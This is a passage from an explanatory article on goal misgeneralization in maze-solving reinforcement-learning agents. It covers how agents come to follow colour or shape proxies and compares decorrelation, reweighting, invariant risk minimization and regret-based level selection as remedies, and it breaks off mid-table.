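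Starting the hidden variables at zero is a simplification. In the fitted model they start at −0.372, so most objects are unattractive before training. With that starting point, the same calculation gives the blue cross a value of 0.57 and the red ring −1.34, which raises the share for the blue cross from 63% to 87%.

### Blocking in the model

An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, so we can follow each feature separately. A second stage of training only needs to raise the new goal's value from its current level to 1.43. If all values start at zero and the model first trains on a red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.60 when the second stage begins, because it is also red. The second stage adds only 0.83 to the red cross's value, and some of that goes to red.

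| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The agent that trains on the red diamond first keeps most of the value it learned for the diamond. Compared with the agent trained only on the red cross, it ends up with more than twice as much value for red and less than half as much for the cross. Reversing the training order raises the value for the cross from 0.36 to 0.82.

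This is enough to change the choice between the blue cross and the red ring. An agent trained only on the red cross prefers the blue cross, but if it trained on a red diamond first, the predicted share for the blue cross falls to 35%. The fitted starting value also gives 35%, so the reversal doesn't depend on the simplification. Both agents learned to reach a red cross as their last goal, and a designer who knew only that could not tell whether an agent would follow colour or shape.

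### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with the KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Version of the model | Fitted to and tested on all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Treats both stages as simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.202 |
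| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which is good evidence that earlier goals persist. Ignoring the order makes little difference overall, even though order clearly matters for some pairs of goals. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture these effects.

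The second column of results is the more useful test because the model had not been fitted to any agent with two stages of training, yet it still did much better than a guess of equal chances. In a separate test, holding out a quarter of the training histories at a time raised the mismatch only from 0.151 to 0.153, so the model was not merely memorizing the agents it had been fitted to.

The model also named the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of pairs with a clear preference. Leaving out attempts that reached neither object and recalculating the preferences lowered this figure to 79.03%. Some of the model's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will reach either object. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices have a mismatch of only 0.092, so the model could still improve.

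### Why the studies disagree

Two of the maze studies seem to show that agents follow colour, at least when the line is red, while the third seems to show that they usually follow shape. The images explain part of the difference. In the original yellow-line experiment, the line was often missing and never larger than a few pixels, which put shape at a disadvantage. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the shapes visible and still found that most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor images can't be the only reason.

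The test also doesn't weigh colour and shape evenly, because a yellow gem shares two colour channels with a yellow line, while a red line shares only one. Brown and Young used red and blue objects, which would share no bright channel on a black background. But their walls were black, so the floor must have been a different colour. If it was white, red and blue crosses would look like the same dark cross in the green channel. An agent that relied on this channel would pursue crosses of either colour and seem to follow shape. This is only a conjecture, but retraining the agents with a different floor colour would test it.

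The answer also depends on which shapes are tested. If Brown and Young had tested only diamonds, they might have concluded that colour is stronger. If they had tested only crosses, shape would have looked even stronger than it did. A thin diagonal line and a gem are different shapes from these, and the similarity table includes neither.

The networks differed as well. Brown and Young's had only three convolutional layers, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the same kind of network as Langosco and colleagues, which is much deeper. The training runs also differed in length and reward. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

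Brown and Young attribute their result to a preference for shape in convolutional networks, citing Ritter and colleagues and *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*. These citations support the explanation less than they appear to, because Ritter and colleagues studied networks trained on ImageNet photographs, which people label largely by shape, and the second paper found colour easier to learn. Brown and Young's result may be specific to their mazes and network.

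### Can a designer predict the proxy?

To predict whether the agent will follow colour or shape, the designer of the green-exit mazes would have to measure both features as the network receives them, after any shrinking of the image and separately in each colour channel. A general ranking of colour and shape would not be enough. An exit that is obvious to a person may cover two pixels in the agent's image, or look like the floor in the channel the agent uses.

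Latent policy gradients could help predict the effect of a new training history, but only after the designer has collected behavioural data from similar agents. Brown and Young ran about 8.2 million test attempts to collect theirs. The method was fitted only to one-stage agents but also worked on two-stage agents, so a designer might be able to use short training runs to predict longer ones. So far, the researchers have tested the method only in small mazes with at most two stages. The model also relies on the values of colour and shape adding up, which may not hold for more complicated goals.

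Any such prediction is limited because an agent's preference can also depend on its random seed. Brown and Young's model gives the same prediction for every agent with the same training history, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that such agents can prefer different objects. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than their examples of single agents, such as the one trained on a red diamond. A designer can estimate how common a preference is by retraining with several seeds, but a preference that occurs in one of every 512 agents still has about a 98% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten.

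## How is a correlation removed from training data?

A designer who can't predict which feature an agent will follow can still change the training data so that the proxy feature no longer predicts reward. This is called decorrelation, and the options for doing it depend on how much of the training set-up the designer controls. Someone who wrote the maze generator can produce any maze, but someone with a fixed set of recordings can only change how much weight each recording gets in training.

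### Drawing each property separately

In the green-exit mazes, placing an exit also sets its colour. The designer can instead have the generator choose each property with a separate random draw. It might draw one of 16 positions along the outer wall, one of four colours, and one of three shapes for the frame around the opening. As long as no draw depends on the result of another, the colour of an exit gives no information about its position or shape.

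A generator can bring a correlation back if it discards levels after placing the objects. For example, if it rejects every maze whose exit is too close to the start, the exit's position will depend on where the agent begins. Brown and Young avoid this kind of problem by placing the objects last. Their generator makes each square a wall with probability 0.2, discards mazes with unreachable squares, and then puts the agent and the goal on random free squares.

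Choosing the exit's position independently for each maze is enough to break the correlation between the exit and a particular position. Every maze has an upper right corner, so an agent that always goes there fails whenever the exit is somewhere else. Colour is harder to deal with, because even if the exit is red in one maze and blue in the next, it is still the only coloured thing in the maze when the walls and floor are always grey. An agent that heads for anything coloured will solve every level.

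The designer therefore also needs coloured distractors. The table shows the average reward of three agents under three generators, assuming that an agent stays at the first object it picks, chooses at random between equally attractive objects, and gets no reward if it finds nothing it is looking for.

| Generator | Heads for green | Heads for anything coloured | Heads for the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
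| Exit always green, nothing else coloured | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exit in one of four colours, nothing else coloured | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exit and one distractor, each in one of four colours | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Varying the exit's colour removes the reward for following green, but only the distractor removes the reward for following colour in general.

The distractor's appearance has to vary too. If it is always an apple, the agent can learn to go to the coloured thing that isn't an apple, and this rule may fail when the distractor is a ball. A better distractor is a painted niche in the outer wall, with its colour and frame drawn from the same lists as the exit's. The niche then differs from the exit only in that it doesn't lead outside.

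### What a distractor changes in training

Brown and Young's model of hidden variables shows how a distractor affects what an agent learns. Suppose the agent reaches the goal with probability *p*(goal), the distractor with probability *p*(distractor), and neither with probability *p*(neither). Apart from a common factor, each training step in the model changes the hidden variables by

(1 − *p*(goal)) × goal's features − *p*(distractor) × distractor's features

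where the model first multiplies the features by its table of sensitivities. Without a distractor, the second term disappears and training only strengthens the features of the goal.

Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. The cross gets a push of 1 − *p*(goal) and the ring gets a push of −*p*(distractor). Red belongs to both objects, so its push is the sum of the two, which equals *p*(neither). When all three outcomes are equally likely, the cross gets 2/3 and red gets 1/3. In the same model without the distractor, the cross and red would each get 1/2.

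The difference grows as the agent becomes more competent. Once it almost always reaches one of the two objects, *p*(neither) is close to zero, so red receives almost no further push. The cross still receives one, so further improvement has to come from shape. A blue ring would not have this effect, because red would belong only to the goal and would receive as large a push as the cross. In a single maze, a distractor therefore reduces the push on a colour only if it has that colour. If the generator draws both colours independently from four, they match in a quarter of the mazes. Across the rest, each colour appears on the distractor as often as on the exit.

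There is some evidence that the model handles distractors correctly. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained with them. The mismatch was 0.154, compared with 0.366 when assuming that all choices were equally likely. But the distractor had one fixed colour and shape in each stage of training, and Brown and Young did not test how agents behave after training with randomly varied distractors.

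### Counting the combinations

An exit with one of four colours, 16 positions and three shapes has 4 × 16 × 3 = 192 possible combinations. A generator that always puts a green exit of one shape in one corner produces only one of them. If the designer generates 1,000 mazes and chooses each property independently, each combination appears about five times on average, and about one combination will probably never appear. Adding a distractor with its own colour and shape in one of the 15 remaining positions raises the number of combinations to 192 × 180 = 34,560.

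Training doesn't need to cover all of these, because colour stops predicting reward once it is independent of whether an object is the exit. In a finite set of mazes, random draws make the two only approximately independent. With one exit and one distractor per maze, the chance correlation between green and the exit is typically about 0.07 in 100 mazes and 0.02 in 1,000. It soon becomes negligible if a generator produces a new maze for every attempt.

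The number of cells matters more when someone has to build or check the mazes by hand. Each added property multiplies it, so five floor colours would turn 192 cells into 960. The designer also has to think of the possibility that floor colour could correlate with the exit, because a generator can only vary properties that someone has written into it.

### Reweighting a fixed set of mazes

Suppose the designer has 1,000 finished mazes and can't make more. Each has two openings in the outer wall, the exit and a false opening with a wall right behind it, and one of the two is green. The green opening is the exit in 900 mazes and the false opening in the other 100. Over all 2,000 openings, the correlation between being green and being the exit is

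0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

This is the share of exits that are green minus the share of false openings that are green.

The designer can bring the correlation to zero by giving the exceptions more weight. Each group should have a total weight of 500, so each ordinary maze gets a weight of 500/900, or about 0.556, and each exception gets 500/100, or 5. In reinforcement learning, the simplest way to apply these weights is to draw each exception nine times as often as each ordinary maze. An agent that heads for green then averages a reward of 0.50 instead of 0.90, the same as an agent that picks an opening at random.

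Reweighting makes training noisier, because a few mazes now have a large influence. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average about as precise:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

So the 1,000 weighted mazes are worth about 360 unweighted ones. This is still better than discarding 800 ordinary mazes to balance the groups, which would leave only 200.

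The weights also have to be about right. If the designer drew each exception 18 times as often as an ordinary maze instead of nine, the correlation would be −0.33, and green would become a sign of the false opening. An agent could then earn reward by avoiding green, a habit that is just as contingent. Even with the right weights, a large network may behave much as if it had been trained without them.

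If green marks the exit in all 1,000 mazes, reweighting them leaves the correlation at 1. Balancing the data would require giving a total weight of 500 to mazes where green doesn't mark the exit, and there are none. The designer has to add such mazes or change what the agent observes.

### Hiding the feature from the agent

A designer can stop an agent from following exit colour by removing it from the input. If the designer repaints every exit grey in the picture before the network receives it, colour and reward may still be correlated in the mazes, but the agent can't see the colour. This works even if the data contain no exceptions to the correlation.

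In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) trained agents in small mazes where the agent had to pick up a key and go through a locked door to reach the goal. In training, the key and door were red when the door was at the north end of a wall, green when it was in the centre and blue when it was at the south end. An agent could therefore memorize one route per colour without looking for the door. In the test mazes, the key and door were always grey.

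The researchers trained agents with the same network but different filters on the image. One filter recoloured the key and door grey. Another kept the colour but added false doors of the same colour, so the agent couldn't see which door was real. A third did both. The table gives the average regret over five training runs, scaled so that the maximum is 1. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would with the best possible policy. The researchers estimated that policy for the test mazes by training an agent directly in them.

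| What the filter hides | Regret in training | Regret in test | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| The colours | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The real door | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Both | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.256 | 0.023 |

The last two columns divide the test regret between two parts of the network. The first part turns the image into a short list of features, and the second uses those features to choose an action. Hüyük and colleagues kept the first part fixed and retrained the second in the test mazes. The drop in regret after retraining is the decision part of the regret, and the regret that remains is the recognition part.

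Hiding the colours worked perfectly, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The filter painted the key and door the same grey as in the test, so the training and test mazes looked identical to this agent. The result confirms that the agent didn't need the colours to solve the task, but it doesn't show how well hiding them works when the test differs from training in other ways.

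With the real door hidden, the agent could rely only on colour, and it failed when the colours were gone. The retrained second part recovered little, because the features from the first part seem to have carried information about colour but not about the door. Without any filter, most of the regret was in the decision part. That agent apparently extracted useful information about the door but mixed it with the colour, so a grey door looked like a new situation. The division of regret between the two parts is uncertain for this agent, because both varied greatly between runs.

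An agent can do worse with a misleading cue than with no cue. The agent that could see neither cue did worse in training than the others, but much better in the test than the agent that could see only colour. It probably learned a route that works reasonably well wherever the door is.

Hüyük and colleagues also tried to make the unfiltered agent ignore colour by reducing the number of channels at the end of the first part below the original 64, which left less room to store features. This lowered the decision part of the regret, but the network then relied more on colour and total regret did not improve. A smaller network therefore can't replace a filter that removes the right feature.

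Their experiments with Pong had two cues to hide. They made the game deterministic and added a progress bar that counted frames, so an agent could play well in training by timing its moves. They also added decorative images that changed with the game. Hiding the bar reduced regret with new starting positions from 0.655 to 0.001, but regret with new decorations fell only from 0.699 to 0.642. Hiding the decorations as well reduced it to 0.006.

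Converting an image to greyscale can leave its colours distinguishable by their brightness. A common conversion formula gives pure green a brightness of about 150 on a scale of 0 to 255, and pure red about 76. If every exit is green and everything else is red, the exit will still be the brightest object after the conversion. To prevent this, the designer has to give all the objects the same grey, as Hüyük and colleagues did.

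Some features can't be removed because the agent needs them for its task. If red keys open red doors, the agent needs to see colour even if the colour of the exit is irrelevant. Position is even harder to remove, because an agent can't plan a route through a maze without some information about where things are.

### Reweighting without naming the proxy

Reweighting by colour can strengthen another correlation. Suppose the exit is the left of the two openings in half of the 900 ordinary mazes but in 80 of the 100 exceptions. In the full set, the correlation between being on the left and being the exit is only 0.06. Once each exception has a weight of 5, the correlation rises to 0.30, because those 100 mazes count for more. A designer who balances only colour may not notice this.

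Stable learning methods look for weights on the training examples that make all the measured features independent of one another, so the designer doesn't have to identify the proxy. If a proxy such as colour varies independently of the features that determine the answer, it no longer helps to predict the answer, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that relies on it.

One way to find the weights starts with a table that has one row per example and one column per feature. In the two-opening mazes, each row would be an opening, with columns for whether it is green and whether it leads outside. The designer copies the table and shuffles each column separately. This keeps the frequency of every feature but breaks the links between them. A classifier then learns to tell real rows from shuffled ones. If it gives a row a probability *q* of being shuffled, the row's weight is

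*q* / (1 − *q*)

Green exits make up 45% of the real rows but only 25% of the shuffled ones, so *q* is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45), or 0.357, and the weight is 0.556. Grey exits make up 5% of the real rows and 25% of the shuffled ones, so *q* is 0.833 and the weight is 5. These are the same weights as before, but the designer found them without deciding that colour was the problem.

The effective sample shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose the exit is green in 900 of 1,000 mazes and on the left in 900, and its colour and position are independent. Only ten mazes would then have a grey exit on the right, and each would need a weight of 25. The effective sample would fall from 360 with one feature to 130 with two. A third feature of the same kind would reduce it to 47.

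The columns also have to contain meaningful features. A single pixel can't be a proxy for the exit the way colour or position can, and balancing thousands of pixels would take more data than any realistic data set contains. The designer can use features from a trained network instead, but that network may have learned colour well and shape badly. Stable learning also can't find weights that remove a perfect correlation, and neither could the designer by hand.

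### Comparing environments

A designer who doesn't know which features to measure may still know where each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose using this information to find features whose relation to the answer stays the same across sources. They imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with a green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% of those from the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs in strength, whereas a cow has the same recognizable features everywhere.

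Researchers usually shuffle all their data together before training. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this hides how correlations differ between sources, because the pooled pictures show a single strong link between cows and grass. They keep the sources separate and call each one an environment. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

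Changing how much each environment counts doesn't remove the correlation, because any mixture of the two countries has pastures in 80% to 90% of its cow pictures. Training that minimizes the loss in the worst environment can also keep the misleading feature. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, its solution meets the condition for a minimum of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Weighting individual examples can do more, as in the two-opening mazes, but the designer has to know which pictures show a pasture.

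In practice, IRM trains a network on the sum, over all environments, of

loss + λ × (slope)²

The slope is the rate at which multiplying all the network's scores by a number slightly above 1 would change the loss in that environment. If the slope is zero, the scores are already the best size for that environment. The number λ sets how much a non-zero slope counts.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, the red and green digit task that Pezeshki and colleagues later used to study gradient starvation. Shape predicts the label in 75% of the images. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but in only 10% in the test environment.

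The slopes could separate the two features, as a short calculation shows. The colour rule that scores best on the pooled data is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. A shape rule can have the right confidence in both. The table also includes a rule that gives every image a score of zero.

| Rule | Total loss | Slope in first environment | Slope in second environment |
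|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.845 | 0.087 | −0.087 |
| Shape | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Same score for every image | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |

Colour has the lower loss, so the model learns to use it in ordinary training. Its squared slopes add up to only 0.015, so λ has to be about 20 before the shape rule has a lower total than every rule based on colour alone. Because the last rule has no slope, training with a large λ may reach it first and stay there, even though it is worse than the shape rule at any λ.

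*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the experiment, had this problem. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy. After much tuning, it reached more than 70% accuracy in training and more than 60% in the test, close to the published results, but training was often unstable and depended on the random seed.

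HyperAI's *Image Classification On Colored Mnist With*, a table of results collected from several papers, lists a test accuracy of 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ordinary training. A model using shape alone could reach at most 75%, so IRM removed most of the reliance on colour in this task. A later method has the highest figure in the table, 69.6%. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large scores did about as well without separate environments, so the benchmark is poor evidence that comparing environments is better than other approaches.

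### Does the method find what stays the same?

IRM was less successful in later experiments that changed details of the task. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) included versions that swapped the roles of the features, so that colour had the stable relation to the label and the digit's shape did not. The practical version of IRM failed most clearly in these cases. If the method reliably found the stable feature, it should not matter whether that feature was colour or shape.

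*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports another failure, on a version of the task with two colours per label. The researchers first divided the images into four environments, each with a fixed colour for each label. They then tried two environments, where each label's colours were split 60:40 in one and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, but training on greyscale images "worked perfectly".

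The way the colours were assigned may explain this. If the two labels had no colours in common, every colour identified its label in all the environments, however the ratios changed. The link between colour and label would have been just as stable as the one between shape and label, so IRM's criterion would not have excluded it. The same would happen if two maze generators both made every exit green.

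The theory behind IRM also requires environments that differ in enough ways. For a linear problem with *d* inputs and a representation of rank *r*, roughly the number of independent features it keeps, Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee requires more than

*d* − *r* + *d*/*r*

environments. With ten inputs and a rank of five, that means at least eight. They consider this pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar guarantee for non-linear networks. Dividing one data set at random doesn't help, because all the parts would have the same correlations. Dividing it by some other property can create new misleading correlations.

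### Which method fits which designer?

The methods differ mainly in what the designer has to know before training and what the data have to contain.

| Method | What the designer must know | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws with distractors | Which properties to vary | A generator, and a reward that is correct in the new levels |
| Reweighting | The proxy feature and its value in every example | Exceptions to the correlation |
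| Hiding | The proxy feature, and that the task doesn't need it | Control over what the agent observes |
| Stable learning | A list of features that includes the proxy | Exceptions to the correlations among the listed features |
| Invariant risk minimization | Which environment each example came from | A correlation that varies between environments |

Independent draws are the best choice for the green-exit mazes because the designer already has the generator, and the reward code gives the right reward whatever the colours are. Reweighting and IRM would fail on the original mazes because green marks every exit. Hiding the colour would work there, but the agent could still use position if every exit was also in the same corner.

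Recent work on maze agents has also focused on the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, with training that selects levels by regret. Neither method requires the designer to know the proxy. The researchers do assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once they have been found, and that the reward is reliable there. They suggest that simulators and learned world models can often supply such levels. Neither their 2025 study nor Brown and Young's 2026 study tests reweighting or IRM in the same mazes, so their results can't be used to rank all five methods.

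If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, reweighting or reordering the levels won't help. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to research on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, incurring a penalty when they ask. An agent trained only on green exits would then ask for help at the first grey one, if it recognized the situation as unfamiliar.

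## How many exceptions to the correlation does training need?

A designer can't always make colour fully independent of the exit, and may not even suspect colour. They may just hope that varied levels will include some exceptions to any correlations. The designer then needs to know how common these exceptions, the distinguishing levels, must be for an agent to learn the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues provided the first evidence with CoinRun, where the proxy is running to the end of the level. They trained agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was in a random place, then counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end. Agents trained with random coins in 2% of levels did this much less often, and more randomization reduced it further. In their usual training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

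Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in this game, but Langosco and colleagues originally reported only that generalization "greatly improved". They tested no share between 0% and 2%, so their experiment doesn't show where the improvement begins.

In their second sweep, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the maze's upper right corner where the cheese could appear, from size 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese was placed at random, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect predictor of the cheese's location.

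The two results are hard to compare. In a 5 × 5 region, the cheese is rarely on the corner square itself, so nearly every maze is an exception to "go to the corner square". But a mouse that heads for the corner and looks around when it gets close might take only ten extra steps, which reduces its reward by about 1% at a discount of 0.999 per step. It loses no reward in any of these mazes by ignoring the far side. In CoinRun, an agent can lose the whole reward when the coin is placed randomly, so it may learn more from a few such levels than from many mazes with the cheese near the corner.

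### Three tasks with rare exceptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of much smaller shares of exceptions. They built three grid worlds based on the earlier tasks, each with one generator for ordinary levels and another for exceptions. They trained agents on mixtures containing from 0.001% to 10% exceptions, as well as on ordinary levels alone and exceptions alone.

| Task | Ordinary levels | Exceptions | Proxy goal |
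|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese on a random free square | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same random square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | Collect keys |

The mazes are 13 × 13 squares, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent receives a stack of yes-or-no grids, called channels, that mark the positions of the walls, the mouse and each kind of object. It earns a reward of 1 for the cheese, or for each chest. An attempt lasts at most 128 steps. In Cheese on a Dish, it also ends when the mouse reaches the dish, so a mouse that goes there first gets no reward.

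The baseline method was domain randomization over each mixture. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. Training ran 256 copies of the game in parallel, in rounds of 128 steps. If each copy received one new level per round, an agent in either cheese task would have seen about 1.56 million levels, with the following numbers of exceptions.

| Share of exceptions | Average number per round of 256 levels | Number in the whole run |
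|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 156,000 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,560 |
| 0.01% | 0.026 | 156 |
| 0.001% | 0.0026 | 16 |

After training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the agents on 256 exceptions. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of their training levels were exceptions. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

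The agents that failed still solved ordinary levels well. In the exceptions, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Their low scores therefore show goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

If the estimate in the table is right, more than 10,000 exceptions failed to correct the mouse in Cheese in the Corner when they made up only 1% of training. The absolute number of exceptions is therefore a poor guide to whether they will correct a model. For example, adding a thousand grey exits to a set of a million mazes may change very little about what the model learns.

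Training can also include too many exceptions. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did worse in the ordinary levels, because they had never seen a level where keys were scarce.

### Why do the thresholds differ?

One factor is how prominently the proxy appears in the input. In their main experiments on Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed the dish in six identical channels and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When the dish had a single channel, domain randomization was fairly robust even with very few exceptions, and adding channels made it much more likely to fail. Because the levels and rewards stayed the same, this is direct evidence that salience changes the number of exceptions needed.

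Training length also matters, though less. With 0.1% exceptions in Cheese on a Dish, agents gradually stopped following the dish as training continued beyond 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, in which a smaller share of exceptions is enough if training gets closer to the optimum. The colour weight in the two-weight classifier faded slowly in a similar way. But longer training helped less when exceptions were rarer, and domain randomization was still less robust after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods described below were after 200 million.

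Neither factor explains why Cheese on a Dish needed fewer exceptions than Cheese in the Corner, since the extra dish channels should have had the opposite effect. The difference may come from the ordinary levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the two objects can be anywhere, so the mouse already learns to reach every part of the maze, and it needs the exceptions only to learn which object to follow. In Cheese in the Corner, every ordinary route ends at the same square, so the mouse has to learn from the exceptions both to look for the cheese and to navigate to other places.

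In Keys and Chests, the likely reason is that the agent loses little reward in each exception. An agent that collects surplus keys can still open the chests afterwards. If it doesn't run out of time, a delay of 30 steps reduces the discounted reward for a chest by only 3%. The training gap is the share of exceptions multiplied by the loss in each, so exceptions with a small loss have to be more common to have the same effect. Both explanations are conjectures, because no experiment has varied these properties separately.

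Some nominal exceptions also provide no training signal. In about 7% of the mazes with randomly placed cheese, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no policy can earn a reward. A nominal 10% share of exceptions is therefore effectively about 9.3%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also restricted the exceptions in Cheese in the Corner to a region around the corner, much as Langosco and colleagues had, and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of the region, so this experiment can't show how much domain randomization's threshold depends on the variety of the exceptions.

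This evidence doesn't support 2% or 10% as a general rule. The threshold depends on the proxy, the task and the length of training, and a designer who doesn't know the proxy can't measure the share of exceptions.

### Training against the worst levels

The designer can select levels during training by their regret instead of relying on a fixed share of exceptions. Regret is how far the model's reward falls short of the best possible reward.

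Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax expected regret instead evaluates each policy on the distribution of levels where its average regret is highest. Training then looks for the policy that makes this worst-case regret as low as possible.

The next table applies both rules to the set of a thousand mazes where 20 have a grey exit and a green object in a dead end. The third policy seeks the exit but always gets lost in 20 other mazes.

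| Policy | Average regret over the 1,000 mazes | Regret when the opponent picks the mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the exit | 0 | 0 |
| Seeks green | 0.02 | 1 |
| Seeks the exit, but always gets lost in 20 mazes | 0.02 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, training on average reward could accept any of these policies. Under minimax regret, the same tolerance excludes the colour-seeker, because the opponent would choose only the 20 mazes with grey exits. It also excludes the third policy, so the rule requires competence in every level and doesn't single out wrong goals.

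Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible for every distribution over the levels the opponent could choose from. Unlike Theorem 1, this result doesn't depend on the share of exceptions in training.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The deployment distribution is one of the distributions the opponent could have chosen, so the policy's regret in deployment is no higher than its worst-case regret.
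2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The policy can observe the whole level, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in each one.
3. The worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and so is the regret in deployment.

The proxy goal does not appear in this argument, so the designer does not need to know what it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best for every possible distribution must satisfy the minimax condition. If the opponent falls short of the worst case by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

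It can weaken more when the agent sees only part of the maze. Two mazes might look the same from the start but have exits on opposite sides, and the agent might have time to try only one side. A policy that picks a side at random has a regret of 0.5 in each maze, and no policy can lower the worst case further. The rule then gives the agent no reason to correct mistakes in other mazes that cause less than 0.5 regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement of the rule that could address this.

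If the opponent picked the levels with the lowest reward instead of using regret, it would favour mazes that nobody can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese in the Corner. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes that the generator produced. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible reward in an unsolvable maze is zero, so the agent's regret there is also zero.

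### Finding the exceptions without knowing the proxy

A real training program can't search all possible distributions. The two methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximate the opponent with a buffer, a stored collection of up to 4,096 levels. One of them, robust prioritized level replay, alternates between searching for levels and training on them:

1. The generator draws a batch of new levels from the usual mixture. The agent plays them, but does not learn from them.
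2. The program estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.
3. In about one round out of three, the program draws levels from the buffer instead, with a preference for high regret. The agent trains on these levels, and the program updates their estimates.

Suppose an agent in the green-exit mazes has learned to go for green. It no longer misses reward in the ordinary mazes, so these gradually drop out of the buffer. Mazes with a grey exit stay, because its regret in them is 1. If 2% of new mazes are exceptions, a batch of 256 contains about five, and 800 batches would contain enough to fill the buffer. The agent would then train almost entirely on mazes where following green fails. Once it learned to go for the exit instead, its regret in those mazes would fall and the program would favour other mazes.

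The program does this without any information about colour. It needs only the rewards and an estimate of what the agent could have earned.

The other method is called ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels". After each round of training, it also copies the levels it has just used and makes 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret in the edited copies, which can also enter the buffer.

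In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into an exception. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, the edits never moved the cheese. But exceptions remained exceptions after editing, so ACCEL could produce many variants of a single rare maze. With level replay, the generator has to produce each exception.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the difficult part is the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways to get it. The first is available in practice and uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level:

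estimated regret = highest reward so far − latest average reward

The second uses an exact solution of the level. In the two cheese tasks, a standard algorithm finds the length *d* of the shortest path, and the best possible discounted reward is 0.999^(*d* − 1). In Keys and Chests, a program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so these results show what the methods could achieve with better estimates.

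### Did it work?

In most cases, both methods trained the agent on a much larger share of exceptions than the generator supplied, and agents learned the intended goal at shares where domain randomization failed.

| Task | Exceptions needed with domain randomization | Results with regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|
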